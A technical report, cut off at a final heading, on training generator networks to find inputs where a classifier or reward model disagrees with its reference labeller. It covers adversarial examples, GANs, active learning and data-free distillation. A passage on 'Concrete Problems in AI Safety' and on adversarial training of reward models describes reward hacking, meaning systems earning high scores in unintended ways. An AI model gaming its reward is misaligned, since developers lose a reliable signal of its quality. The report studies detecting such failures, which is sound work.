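# Using generator networks to find inputs where a classifier and its reference labeller disagree

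## What is being searched for, and why ordinary test data miss it

A learned classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into categories after training on labelled examples. The inputs might be photographs of road signs or, for a spam filter, emails. A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training, also counts as a classifier when developers use it to rank good answers above bad ones. The labels treated as correct can come from a person, a panel of people, a larger network, a simulator, or a program that checks answers against a key. The classifier copies this source imperfectly. To estimate how often it errs, developers normally set aside some labelled examples before training and count its mistakes on them afterwards.

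That count misses any mistake that no held-out example triggers. To look for such mistakes, researchers train a generator network to produce inputs on which the classifier and its reference labeller disagree. The labeller labels these inputs, the developers add them to the training data and retrain the classifier, and the search starts again. Repeating this process could make the classifier agree with the labeller more often, but it could also shift the mistakes to inputs that nobody has checked yet. Telling these outcomes apart requires exact definitions.

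### The disagreement region

Let f be the learned classifier and o the reference labeller, whose labels count as correct. The classifier returns a label for any input, even television static, but the labeller can label only some inputs. For example, a person who must decide whether a grey smear is a "3" or an "8" has no right answer to give. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines o on a domain O, the set of images it can label, and f on all images. It defines an "unrestricted adversarial example" as any x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x). The inputs in O are the valid inputs, and those on which f and o differ make up the disagreement region. A corner case is a member of that region that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

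Researchers draw the boundary of O in different places, and that choice determines which inputs count. For Song and colleagues, O contains the images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, admit any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers with a much stricter rule, under which an image counts only if every human judge agrees that it plainly shows a bird, or plainly shows a bicycle. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people check such examples, starts from the whole distribution of labels that annotators give an image rather than a single answer. A strict rule makes each case in the disagreement region hard to dispute, but it also excludes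 borderline images, on which a classifier may well do badly.

### Two error rates

Let p be the natural distribution, meaning the inputs f will receive in use and their frequencies. The error rate, err(p), is the probability that f(x) ≠ o(x) when x is drawn from p. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) defines error the same way. Let q be the search distribution, meaning the inputs the generator produces and their frequencies. The failure rate, err(q), is the probability that f(x) ≠ o(x) when x is drawn from q. Both rates count only valid inputs.

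Developers hope that held-out test data are a sample from p. Such data give a good estimate of err(p) when mistakes are common, but they can easily miss rare ones. If f errs with probability ε on each independent draw, the probability of seeing no mistakes in n draws is (1 − ε)^n. At n = 1/ε that probability is still about 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes roughly 3/ε draws. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. The company would have to test over at least 100 million miles before a record without such accidents meant much.

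The same group ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid. After they had trained it for 300,000 episodes to stay on its feet, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall. They then trained a predictor of falls on records from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent, and used it to pick the starting poses for the test. The median dropped to 33 episodes. This method filters random draws rather than using a generator network, but the gain has the same source, because the tester samples from a distribution q that concentrates on likely failures instead of from p.

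Such a search is meant to produce a high err(q), so a high err(q) alone is little evidence about err(p), and err(q) can fall while err(p) rises. Uesato and colleagues estimated err(p) from samples of q by weighting each sampled case by p(x)/q(x) and averaging the weighted failures. This estimate is unbiased provided q covers every place where p has failures. They knew the weights because they had built q by accepting or rejecting draws from p. With a generator network, the weights usually aren't available, so anyone who wants both rates has to measure both.

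### From a GAN to a search

The generator in much of this work comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way of producing data that resemble a given collection. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an input G(z), say an image. The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real and not G's work. Training revolves around one quantity:

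V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x, and the second is over random z. D is trained to increase V by giving outputs near 1 on real images and near 0 on generated ones, while G is trained to decrease V. This is a zero-sum game, since one network's gain is the other's loss. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a later introduction to GANs, explains that it is also called "minimax" because, in the solution, G minimises what D has maximised.

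In practice, training alternates between the two networks, with one or more small updates to D on a batch of real and generated images, then one to G. Early in training, D rejects G's images with such high confidence that log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and provides almost no gradient for training G, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. They also prove that, for a fixed G, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated images. G then does best when p_g equals p_data, in which case D outputs one half everywhere. The proof assumes that D and G can be arbitrary functions, so its guarantee does not extend to actual networks. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes the available training methods as practical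 ones and "not exact saddle solvers".

Two of the weaknesses that Goodfellow and colleagues list matter for a search. G can collapse, mapping many different z to the same image, and a search using a collapsed generator would find the same error repeatedly. Also, p_g has no explicit formula, so you can draw as many images from G as you like but cannot calculate how probable a particular image was, which you would need to compute the weights p(x)/q(x).

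A GAN that reached its ideal would be useless for finding corner cases. It would reproduce the training distribution, and errors would be as rare in its output as in the data. Dunn and colleagues therefore add a reward for misclassification. Their generator receives a class y along with the random numbers, the intended label, and tries to produce an image of that class. Alongside the usual GAN loss they minimise a second one,

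f(x)_y − max f(x)_c over all classes c other than y,

where f(x)_c is the score f gives to class c. If the generator was to draw a 3, and f scores the result 2 for "3" and 5 for "8", the added loss is −3. Training tries to lower both losses at once, which favours images that pass for real and that f gets wrong. Simply minimising their sum crippled the training, so Dunn and colleagues multiply the two instead, after passing each through a function that stays positive and flattens out as the loss falls. An image that f already gets clearly wrong then earns little for being more wrong still. f itself stays frozen throughout.

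That formula does not include the labeller o. No one can consult a person at every training step or compute a gradient through their judgement, so the formula uses the intended label in place of o's answer. This goes wrong if the generator draws an 8 when the intended label is 3, because f is right to answer "8" but the result still counts as a success under the loss. The ordinary GAN loss is supposed to prevent this, but Dunn and colleagues found that when they trained a generator on both losses from scratch, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a generator that had already learned to make realistic images reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

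One round of search and retraining then goes like this:

1. Freeze f in its current state.
2. Train the generator against f, with the added reward for disagreement.
3. Draw a batch from the generator and discard whatever o cannot label.
4. Obtain o's label for the rest, or accept the intended label in its place, and pick out the cases where f differs.
5. Add those cases to the training data, next to the original examples and the finds of earlier rounds (keeping the earlier finds is known as replay), and train f on the whole.
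6. Measure err(p) on fresh natural inputs, and err(q) on the output of a generator trained afresh against the new f.

The tester can easily go wrong in the last step by reusing the old generator, because err(q) then mostly measures whether f has memorised the old cases.

### A threshold and a pocket

In a simple example, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely under p, and o labels everything from 0.5 upward "positive". A learner built to assume a single threshold can search for it by bisection. It queries 0.5 and gets "positive", queries 0.25 and gets "negative", then queries 0.375, and so on. Each label halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1024 wide, just under 0.001.

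Ten random points locate the threshold far less precisely. They only place it between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one, a gap with an expected width of 2(1 − 2^−11)/11, or about 0.18. (If one side has no points, the gap runs to the end of the line.) Cohn and colleagues note that, in general, the number of queries bisection needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, whereas the number random sampling needs grows at least in proportion to it.

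Now add a pocket. Besides everything from 0.5 upward, o also labels "positive" the inputs from 0.10 to 0.12. The learner's ten queries are the same as before, since 0.25 is the lowest point it asks about and the rest climb back towards 0.5. It ends up with the same threshold, and it is wrong on the whole pocket: 2% of natural inputs. Another thousand bisections would refine the threshold and leave the 2% where it is. (Random testing, for once, has the edge here, though it needs 149 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the pocket at all.)

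f's own uncertainty would not reveal the pocket. Suppose f's probability of "positive" follows the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). The probability is one half at 0.5 but 0.0004 at 0.11, in the middle of the pocket, so a search that ranks inputs by f's uncertainty would start at 0.5 and reach the pocket close to last. A search that ranks inputs by disagreement between f and o would reach the pocket first, but it needs o or some stand-in for o, whereas measuring uncertainty needs only f.

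Cohn and colleagues show the same failure with a real network. The network had to learn a concept made up of two separate triangles, but the random starting sample contained no point from the right-hand one. Their naive query rule requested labels wherever the network's output lay between 0.1 and 0.9. After ten iterations, its queries had all been in the left half of the input space, and it had not found the second triangle. Brown and colleagues note that image classifiers often report high confidence on blatant errors, so trusting a network only when it is sure does not protect against them.

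Measuring the spread between several models does not always help either. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from different random seeds. They compared the models' disagreement on ordinary chatbot answers with the quality of those answers, as scored by a stronger "gold" model, and found almost no correlation (−0.05). On answers from a generator trained to exploit the reward model, the correlation was −0.70. Uncertainty is therefore informative about quality mainly when it is already high.

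A disagreement signal also gives the search no guidance outside the pocket. Moving from 0.20 to 0.15 brings the search nearer but earns no reward, so the generator must reach the pocket by some other means. A generator that learned what positives look like from natural data may do so, because the pocket holds about 4% of all positives. But if the data happened to contain nothing from the pocket, training on them would no more lead the generator to produce inputs there than it would lead f to label those inputs correctly. Song and colleagues gave their generator an advantage here by training it on every partition of the data, including the test images, while the classifiers under attack were trained only on the training partition.

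The pocket also shows that err(q) can fall while err(p) rises. Suppose a generator puts all its output in the pocket, so that err(q) is 100% and err(p) is 2%. The developers collect these cases with correct labels and retrain f on them, but f overgeneralizes and now answers "positive" everywhere from 0.05 to 0.17. On new draws from the same generator, err(q) is zero. Under p, however, f is now wrong from 0.05 to 0.10 and from 0.12 to 0.17, so err(p) has risen from 2% to 10%.

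### Where the idea comes from

The theory predates GANs. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that question an oracle about an unknown set. A membership query asks whether a single item belongs to the set. An equivalence query asks whether a whole hypothesis is correct. If it isn't, the oracle returns a counterexample, an item that belongs to the hypothesis or to the true set but not to both. In this report's terms, a counterexample is a point in the disagreement region. In one of Angluin's examples, a learner trying to work out when one poker hand beats another guesses that "the first hand wins if it has two or three cards of equal value". The oracle could answer with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand loses.

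Counterexamples can quickly narrow down a set of N candidate hypotheses. The learner submits a hypothesis that labels each item by the candidates' majority vote, and any counterexample eliminates at least half of them. About log₂ N queries are enough, or 20 for a million candidates. These are equivalence queries, which an oracle answers by confirming the hypothesis or returning a counterexample. Angluin grants that it may be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer them, and suggests instead drawing random labelled examples and accepting the hypothesis if it fits them all. This requires the same 1/ε draws as ordinary testing. A trained generator is another substitute for the oracle. Any valid counterexample it finds is as good as the oracle's, but its failure to find one doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

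Angluin had doubts about membership queries too. An expert can certainly classify an X-ray, but the learning program may be unable to make a simulated X-ray with the features it wants to ask about. Generative networks have since removed part of that obstacle. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, list GANs among the ways to synthesise queries, along with the main drawback of doing so, that the result may be something no annotator can label, such as a cross between a number and a letter. (An early experiment by Lang and Baum with handwritten digits failed on this point.)

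Selective sampling, the method of Cohn and colleagues, avoids inputs that cannot be labelled by drawing candidates from p and querying o about only some of them. They define a region of uncertainty as the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses disagree although both fit all the data so far. To approximate it, they train two networks on the same examples, one to label as little of the input space positive as possible and the other to label as much as possible, and query where the two differ. This fixed the triangle failure. On the harder task of predicting whether an electrical grid was secure, error fell modestly, from 4.82% to 4.21% with 2,500 training points. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that for a network with many hidden units, the region of uncertainty can cover the whole input space until the concept is already well learned. Until then, selecting from the region amounts to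 random sampling, so the method may begin to help only after the learner has stopped needing it.

The version that AI safety researchers know best is a short passage by Amodei and colleagues in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They list ten possible remedies for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The first is "adversarial reward functions". An ordinary reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it, so they suggest making it an agent that explores and looks for scenarios that the trained system "claimed were high reward but that a human labels as low reward". They note that this resembles GANs, and add that the checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the system it checks. The passage reports no experiment. Bukharin and colleagues, who train reward models adversarially, point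 out that the proposal was not implemented in 2016 and that using human annotators as it suggests would be expensive and difficult.

### Why this is not the usual adversarial training

Most research on adversarial examples considers a narrower set of inputs. The attacker takes a test image x′ that f classifies correctly and looks for an image x within a small distance ε of it that f gets wrong. Adversarial training then trains f on x with the label of x′, without asking o to label x, on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter the true label. Song and colleagues show that these perturbed images form a subset of the disagreement region, limited by definition to images close to one that has the same true label and that f already classifies correctly.

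A generator search gives up the advantage of a free label, because its images have no labelled original to inherit one from. Dunn and colleagues took ten generated digits that resembled the training set and measured the distance from each to its nearest training image. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, even the closest pair differed by 0.838 at the pixel where they differed most, compared with about 0.1 for a typical perturbation attack. At that distance, the training image's label is no guide to the generated image's true label, which has to come from o or from trusting the generator.

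A perturbation search on the line from 0 to 1 could not have found the pocket, because the nearest positive that f classifies correctly is at about 0.5, which is 0.38 away from the pocket's upper edge. Close to the threshold, the label that a perturbed point inherits from its starting point can also be wrong. For example, a step of 0.01 from 0.505 leads to 0.495, where o assigns a different label.

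## Searching when the reference labeller is a neural network

A disagreement search is easiest to run when the reference labeller is a neural network. This happens in knowledge distillation, where developers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, because the small one runs on cheaper hardware. Here the student is the classifier f and the teacher is the reference labeller o. The teacher can label any image using only some computing time, so the search doesn't need an intended label to stand in for the teacher's. The teacher also returns a probability for every class, and anyone who has its weights can calculate how changing a pixel would change those probabilities. The generator can then train directly on the gradient of the disagreement.

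A teacher network assigns a label to any image, whether it is a photograph or television static. Every image is therefore valid, and the disagreement region can extend anywhere in the space of possible images, of which natural images are a tiny fraction. The "correct" label is whatever label the teacher assigns, even when the teacher is wrong.

Most of the experiments concern data-free distillation, where the developers have the teacher but not its training images, perhaps because the images are medical or too numerous to share. All the student's training images then come from a generator. This helps in judging the search, because no ordinary data contribute to what the student learns.

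### One step for the generator, ten for the student

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trained a generator and a student against each other. For an image x, the teacher T outputs a list of class probabilities t, and the student S outputs a list s. The generator G, a small network with three convolutional layers, turns 100 random numbers into an image. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

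D(T‖S) = Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ / sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the classes i. D is zero when the two lists are identical, and it becomes large when the student gives a tiny probability to a class to which the teacher gives a high one. Each iteration goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random numbers and turn them into images with G.
2. Change G's weights by one gradient step that raises D. The gradient runs back through both T and S to the pixels, and from the pixels into G.
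3. Keep the images fixed and change S's weights by ten gradient steps that lower D.

Here a full round of search, labelling and retraining takes only one iteration, and Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 iterations for one dataset and 50,000 for another. They kept no earlier images for replay. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, attribute forgetting in students of this kind to the constantly shifting supply of images. The student takes ten steps for each generator step, which gives it time to match the teacher on the current batch. Those images then stop producing a high D, so the next generator step has to move elsewhere.

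The order of T and S in the formula matters. If there are ten classes and the student gives each a probability of 0.1, D cannot exceed log 10, about 2.3, whatever the teacher outputs. If the student instead puts 0.999 on one class and splits the rest evenly, D reaches 9.1 on an image that the teacher firmly assigns to another class. A student trained to lower D while the generator is trained to raise it therefore learns to spread its probability across classes, which leaves the generator few confident mistakes to exploit. During training, the top probability averaged about 0.8 for the teacher and only about 0.3 for the student. When Micaelli and Storkey swapped T and S in the formula, or used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure, the student's test accuracy dropped significantly.

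They also tried rewarding the generator for varied images, for images whose label survives added noise, and for images on which the teacher was confident. Each addition made the student worse, and they suspect that training the generator against the student already produces these properties. Adding a term to the student's loss that rewarded its internal layers for being active in the same parts of the image as the teacher's raised accuracy by about two percentage points. This term requires access to the teacher's internals and a student with a similar block structure.

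An experiment with three classes and two input dimensions shows the process without a generator. Points placed away from the data were each moved directly to raise D, while the student trained to lower it. The points moved along the decision boundaries, where the two networks differed most. Once the networks' boundaries lined up, some points drifted away and reached two isolated pockets of other classes. After a few steps, the student's map looked the same as the teacher's.

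This is more than the pocket example in the previous section suggests, because a search outside the pocket there had nothing to guide it. The search probably does better here because this teacher outputs probabilities. A probability that changes gradually has a slope outside the pocket as well as inside, and the search can follow it. The same may not happen with real images, since even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions instead of two.

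### How close the student came

Micaelli and Storkey's main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The teacher had 2.2 million parameters and the student 0.2 million. Trained without any real images, the student reached 83.69% accuracy on the real test set. The same small network reached 91.04% when trained on the real photographs and their labels, and the teacher scored 94.73%. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the student reached 94.06%, against 95.88% for a student distilled on all 73,000 real images. SVHN is arguably the cleaner test, because Micaelli and Storkey chose their training settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them unchanged.

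Distillation from 200 real photographs per class did better than the search in three of six teacher-student pairings on CIFAR-10 and worse in the other three. The search was therefore about as useful as 2,000 of the 50,000 training photographs.

These accuracies measure agreement with the dataset's labels, whereas err(p) here is the rate at which student and teacher disagree. The student was wrong on 16.3% of the test photographs and the teacher on 5.3%, so err(p) was between 11.0% and 21.6% on those photographs, even after 80,000 iterations of searching for disagreements and training the student to remove them.

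The student did well even though, after the first tenth of training, most of the generator's images were high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. Micaelli and Storkey acknowledge the worry that an unconstrained generator might drift into regions irrelevant to photographs, but they argue that those regions offer few opportunities for disagreement. When they gave 1,000 images of pure noise to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the networks labelled nearly all of them "bird" or "frog". If class boundaries are sparse in such regions, a generator that needs boundaries to create disagreement should end up nearer to real images. They also observed that the generator produces adversarial examples, and argue that these still carry useful information, citing work in which classifiers learned from adversarial features alone.

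A control experiment supports the idea that the search itself matters. Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) developed a similar method in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* and compared it with feeding the student other kinds of images. On CIFAR-10, a student distilled on random noise scored 10.1%, which is about chance. Unrelated photographs of street scenes gave 44.5%, and photographs from a similar collection gave 91.2%. The generator's images gave 93.3%, close to the 93.9% from the original training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the generator's images gave 67.7%, far above the street scenes (13.3%) but below the similar photographs (69.0%) and the original data (73.3%).

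These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Fang and colleagues recorded the highest test accuracy that each run reached. A developer with no real images could not tell when accuracy had peaked. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) follows the same practice and describes it as standard in this literature.

### Better boundaries, worse accuracy

Accuracy on test images tells us little about where a network's decision boundaries are, so Micaelli and Storkey measured that separately. They took a real test image that the student and teacher both classified as, say, "cat", and picked another class, say "dog". Then they changed the pixels in small steps that raised the student's probability of "dog", and recorded both networks' probability of "dog" after each step. They call the two series of probabilities transition curves. If the student's boundary between cats and dogs is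 in the same place as the teacher's, the curves rise together. The mean transition error is the absolute difference between the curves, averaged over 100 steps, all the images and all the other classes.

The error was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10 for the student trained on generated images, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a student distilled on real images. Image changes that switched the second student's prediction from one class to another often left the teacher's prediction unchanged, even though this student was more accurate on natural images.

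The two results are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose each input has two features, a and b. In natural inputs, b is always 0 and a is spread evenly from −1 to 1. The teacher labels an input "positive" when a + 10b > 0. A student distilled on natural inputs might learn the rule a − 10b > 0, which agrees with the teacher on all of them. From the natural input a = 1, b = 0, the shortest route across the student's boundary raises b to about 0.1. The student's label changes to "negative" there, but the teacher's stays "positive", with its score rising from 1 to nearly 2.

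A student trained on generated inputs from all over the plane might learn a + 10b > 0.2. Its boundary is parallel and very close to the teacher's, so a path that crosses one soon crosses the other. But on natural inputs, this student is wrong whenever a is between 0 and 0.2, which is 10% of the time.

Something like this probably happened with the images. Training on photographs doesn't push a student to copy the teacher's response to faint high-frequency patterns, which small adversarial steps exploit. The generator produced many such patterns but few images resembling photographs, so training on its output put little pressure on the student to get photographs exactly right. The student's small size may have added to the problem, since a small network that has to match the teacher everywhere has less capacity for any one region. A student with 0.7 million parameters reached 89.71% on CIFAR-10,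 4.3 points below the same network trained on real data. The gap for the 0.2-million-parameter student was 7.4 points.

The measure also misses some disagreements. In a published NeurIPS 2019 review of *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, a reviewer asked why the attack was on the student and not on the teacher. The choice matters because walking across the student's boundaries checks whether each is also a boundary of the teacher, but cannot reveal a teacher boundary that the student lacks. The bisection learner of the previous section would pass almost perfectly, since its one threshold at 0.5 coincides with the labeller's threshold there, but it would still be wrong on the whole pocket. Exposing the pocket would require starting from a point such as 0.2, walking in the direction that raises the teacher's probability of "positive", and noticing that the student's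 probability does not rise too.

### When large disagreement is uninteresting

Fang and colleagues tried to justify training on the generator's worst cases. They define the discrepancy between the two networks as the average absolute difference between their outputs,

D(T, S; G) = E[ (1/n) ‖T(G(z)) − S(G(z))‖₁ ],

where n is the number of outputs and the average is over random z. The "true" discrepancy, in their terms, is the same average over images drawn uniformly from the whole input space. No one can train on a sample large enough to cover that space. But if G always produces images with above-average differences, its discrepancy is an upper bound on the true one, and lowering the bound should lower what lies beneath it.

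The bound holds by construction as long as G keeps finding hard cases. However, it bounds the discrepancy over the whole input space, which is the wrong quantity for someone who cares about natural inputs. An image drawn uniformly from that space is random noise, so a student could match the teacher on nearly all such images, and have a true discrepancy near zero, while getting every photograph wrong.

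They chose absolute differences because the gradients of squared differences and the KL divergence fade as the student's output approaches the teacher's, leaving the generator without a signal. For a squared difference, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the gap. The gradient of an absolute difference keeps its size and only changes sign. Of the four losses they compared on CIFAR-10, the absolute difference gave the best student, though they took five student steps per generator step and the advantage may not carry over to other set-ups.

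With a steady gradient, the generator can drift towards what Fang and colleagues call "abnormal" images, on which the two networks' outputs differ enormously, if the student learns too slowly. For image segmentation, where the networks label every pixel, they therefore had the generator maximise log(1 + D) instead of the discrepancy D, so that the gradient shrinks as D grows. Dunn and colleagues similarly flattened the loss for images that a classifier already gets clearly wrong.

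Two years later, largely the same group had stronger doubts. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, object that images with large disagreement "can be just some outliers" and teach the student little. Their replacement loss for the generator is

L = −KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) · 1{T and S give x the same top class},

leaving out a constant that softens both outputs. The last factor is 1 when the top classes match and 0 when they differ. Take an image of one of two classes, to which the teacher gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the student gives 0.6 and 0.4, the top classes match and the generator earns the divergence, 0.23. If the student gives 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is larger, at 0.55, but the generator earns nothing.

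The loss rewards this generator for images on which the two networks still agree but one is close to changing its answer. These images show where the boundary lies, which a student needs to know to copy it. The loss does not reward disagreement itself, so it would be of little use to a tester who wants a list of actual errors, and it gives the generator no incentive to stay in a region where the student is already wrong.

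The evidence for the objection is weaker than it looks, because Fang and colleagues didn't compare the restricted loss with the ordinary, unrestricted one. With much the same pair of networks as Micaelli and Storkey's, the student reached 90.01% on CIFAR-10 with the restricted loss and 87.71% without it, and 57.91% and 56.88% on CIFAR-100. But the runs without it removed disagreement from the generator's training altogether, so the comparison shows that some pressure towards disagreement helps, but not whether the restriction does.

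### What the teacher remembers of its training data

The method's other main ingredient was a reward for images that a small extra network could tell apart from all earlier ones. In the same ablation, removing this reward lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.0 points, more than removing disagreement did. The method also relied on statistics stored in the teacher. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each internal feature over the training data. A generator can be trained to produce images whose features match these statistics, which pulls q, the distribution of its images, towards p without needing any real photographs.

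The pull toward the stored statistics seems to matter a lot on harder datasets. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reports results for a baseline that combines KL disagreement with those statistics. For one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, the baseline reached 68.09% accuracy, while Micaelli and Storkey's method, which doesn't use the statistics, reached 34.72%. Reruns of the older method vary widely, though, and another table gives 54.31% for the same pair. For a pair on CIFAR-10, the baseline had no advantage, scoring 92.44% against 93.32%.

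The main contribution of Shao and colleagues (journal version 2023, preprint October 2025) is a conditional generator. Like Dunn and colleagues' generator, it receives an intended label y. It also has a separate scale and shift for each class in its internal layers. Its loss favours varied images that the teacher assigns to y, on which the student differs from the teacher, and whose features match the stored statistics. The student is trained both to match the teacher's outputs and to predict y.

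Because the labeller is a network, the loss can include its classification of the image. Dunn and colleagues could not do this with human labellers. Replacing the class-specific layers with ordinary ones reduced accuracy modestly, from 95.33% to 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.39% to 76.32% on CIFAR-100.

*Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports most of the highest current figures. The table below combines that paper's results, which include earlier methods, with the Tiny-ImageNet results from the 2021 and 2025 papers and the conditional generator's results on CIFAR. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of images at 64 by 64 pixels. All figures are test accuracies in per cent, and WRN stands for "wide residual network".

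| Dataset; teacher → student | Teacher | Student on real data | Micaelli and Storkey | Fang and colleagues, 2021 | Shao and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | 94.87 | 91.12 | 83.74 | 90.01 | – | 92.16 |
| CIFAR-10; ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 95.70 | 95.20 | 93.32 | 94.84 | 95.33 | 95.52 |
| CIFAR-100; WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-1 | 75.83 | 65.31 | 36.60 | 57.91 | – | 63.75 |
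| CIFAR-100; ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 77.94 | 77.10 | 67.74 | 77.04 | 77.39 | 77.70 |
| Tiny-ImageNet; ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 66.44 | 64.87 | – | 64.01 | 64.57 | 64.43 |
| ImageNet; ResNet-50 → ResNet-50 | 75.45 | 75.45 | – | – | – | 69.34 |

The first row is the pairing from Micaelli and Storkey's main experiment. The accuracy of the student trained without data has risen from about 84% to 92%, slightly better than the same network trained on the real photographs and labels. This is possible because a teacher's probabilities carry more information than labels alone. A NeurIPS reviewer guessed in 2019 that the original method would weaken on larger datasets, and the CIFAR-100 rows confirm this. Newer methods have closed most of that gap.

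ImageNet, with 1,000 classes at 224 by 224 pixels, remains difficult. Student and teacher have the same architecture there, so a lack of capacity can't explain the six-point gap. The more likely cause is that the generated images still don't cover what photographs contain. Even on CIFAR-10, Lyu and colleagues found that generators of this kind produced recognisable images for some classes and abstract noise for others. The recognisable classes were birds and frogs, the same two that networks predict when given pure noise.

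The generator behind the last column does not search for disagreement, which makes that column awkward evidence of what such a search achieves. The generator's loss rewards images that the teacher classifies confidently, that match the stored statistics, and that a decoder can reconstruct from the teacher's features after the strongest frequencies have been removed. The loss does not use the student's answers. Lyu and colleagues did not test adding a disagreement term. The 2021 ablation suggests it might help by a point or two, but the large gains since 2019 seem to have come mostly from making the generated images more varied and more like natural ones.

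All of this assumes that the developer has no data, which is rare. *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that people compressing a large model usually have some images for checking the result, and reports that training with even a few of them gives a much better student than data-free methods do. Micaelli and Storkey gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 by finishing training with 100 real photographs per class. These experiments do not measure what a generator adds when developers already have plenty of real images, as most people who would use the search to correct a classifier do.

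### When the teacher only answers queries

A company that offers its model as an online service may return class probabilities and keep the weights to itself. The generator then has no gradient through the teacher, but it can estimate one by trial. Let J(x) be the quantity to raise, for instance the disagreement on image x. Nudge x by a small amount σ in q random directions u₁, …, u_q, query the teacher each time, and average:

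ĝ = (1/q) Σ [ (J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x)) / σ ] uᵢ.

Each direction's weight is positive if the direction raises J and negative if it lowers J. With many directions, the average approaches the true gradient. Each estimate takes q + 1 queries, one for each of the q directions and one for J(x). Mukherjee and colleagues describe how MAZE, a method from 2021, uses such an estimate to train a generator to produce inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator's weights is the gradient with respect to the pixels multiplied by the effect of the weights on the pixels. Only the first factor involves the teacher, so only it has to be estimated.

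Their own method has no generator. It starts from smooth random colour gradients and adjusts each image separately until the teacher's probability for a chosen class reaches 0.999. Each step tries eight directions and takes nine queries. Eight directions are very few in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so they sample each direction as a coarse 4×4 or 8×8 grid and enlarge it to full size, which leaves far fewer dimensions to explore.

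For a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, Mukherjee and colleagues used 36 million queries to make 40,000 images, or about 900 per image. An AlexNet teacher on the same dataset needed about 4,800 per image. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is far easier to classify, needed about 14,000. They have no explanation yet for why the architecture matters so much. Training the student added another 200 queries per image, because they altered every image afresh on each of 200 passes and queried the teacher again.

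For the ResNet pair, this gave an accuracy of 87.97%, or 91.32% with 200,000 images. Stopping at a teacher probability of 0.6 cut the queries by 57% but lowered the accuracy to 82.45%. Training a generator could need fewer queries, since each estimate improves weights that all later images share, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare their method with MAZE or related methods.

The search needs even more queries if the teacher returns only its top class. A small change to the input then almost never changes the answer, so J is flat and the gradient estimate is zero except right at a boundary. ZSDB3KD, an earlier method for this case, first has to find the boundary and then measure how far each image lies from it. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that it needed at least 55,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, for a student that reached 59.46% accuracy. A human labeller also gives only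 a class, and at ten seconds per answer would need more than 150 hours to answer the queries for one image.

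## Searching for misclassified images when people are the reference

When people are the reference labeller, a search has to rely on the intended label, which is the class requested from the generator. One of the searches below trained its generator for 45,000 steps on batches of 100 images, so having people label every image would have taken 4.5 million judgements. People therefore judge only the images the search returns, after it has ended.

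There are two main ways to run such a search. Song and colleagues keep the generator fixed and look for random numbers that make it produce an image that f misclassifies. Dunn and colleagues change the generator's weights so that most random numbers lead to such an image.

### Searching a fixed generator

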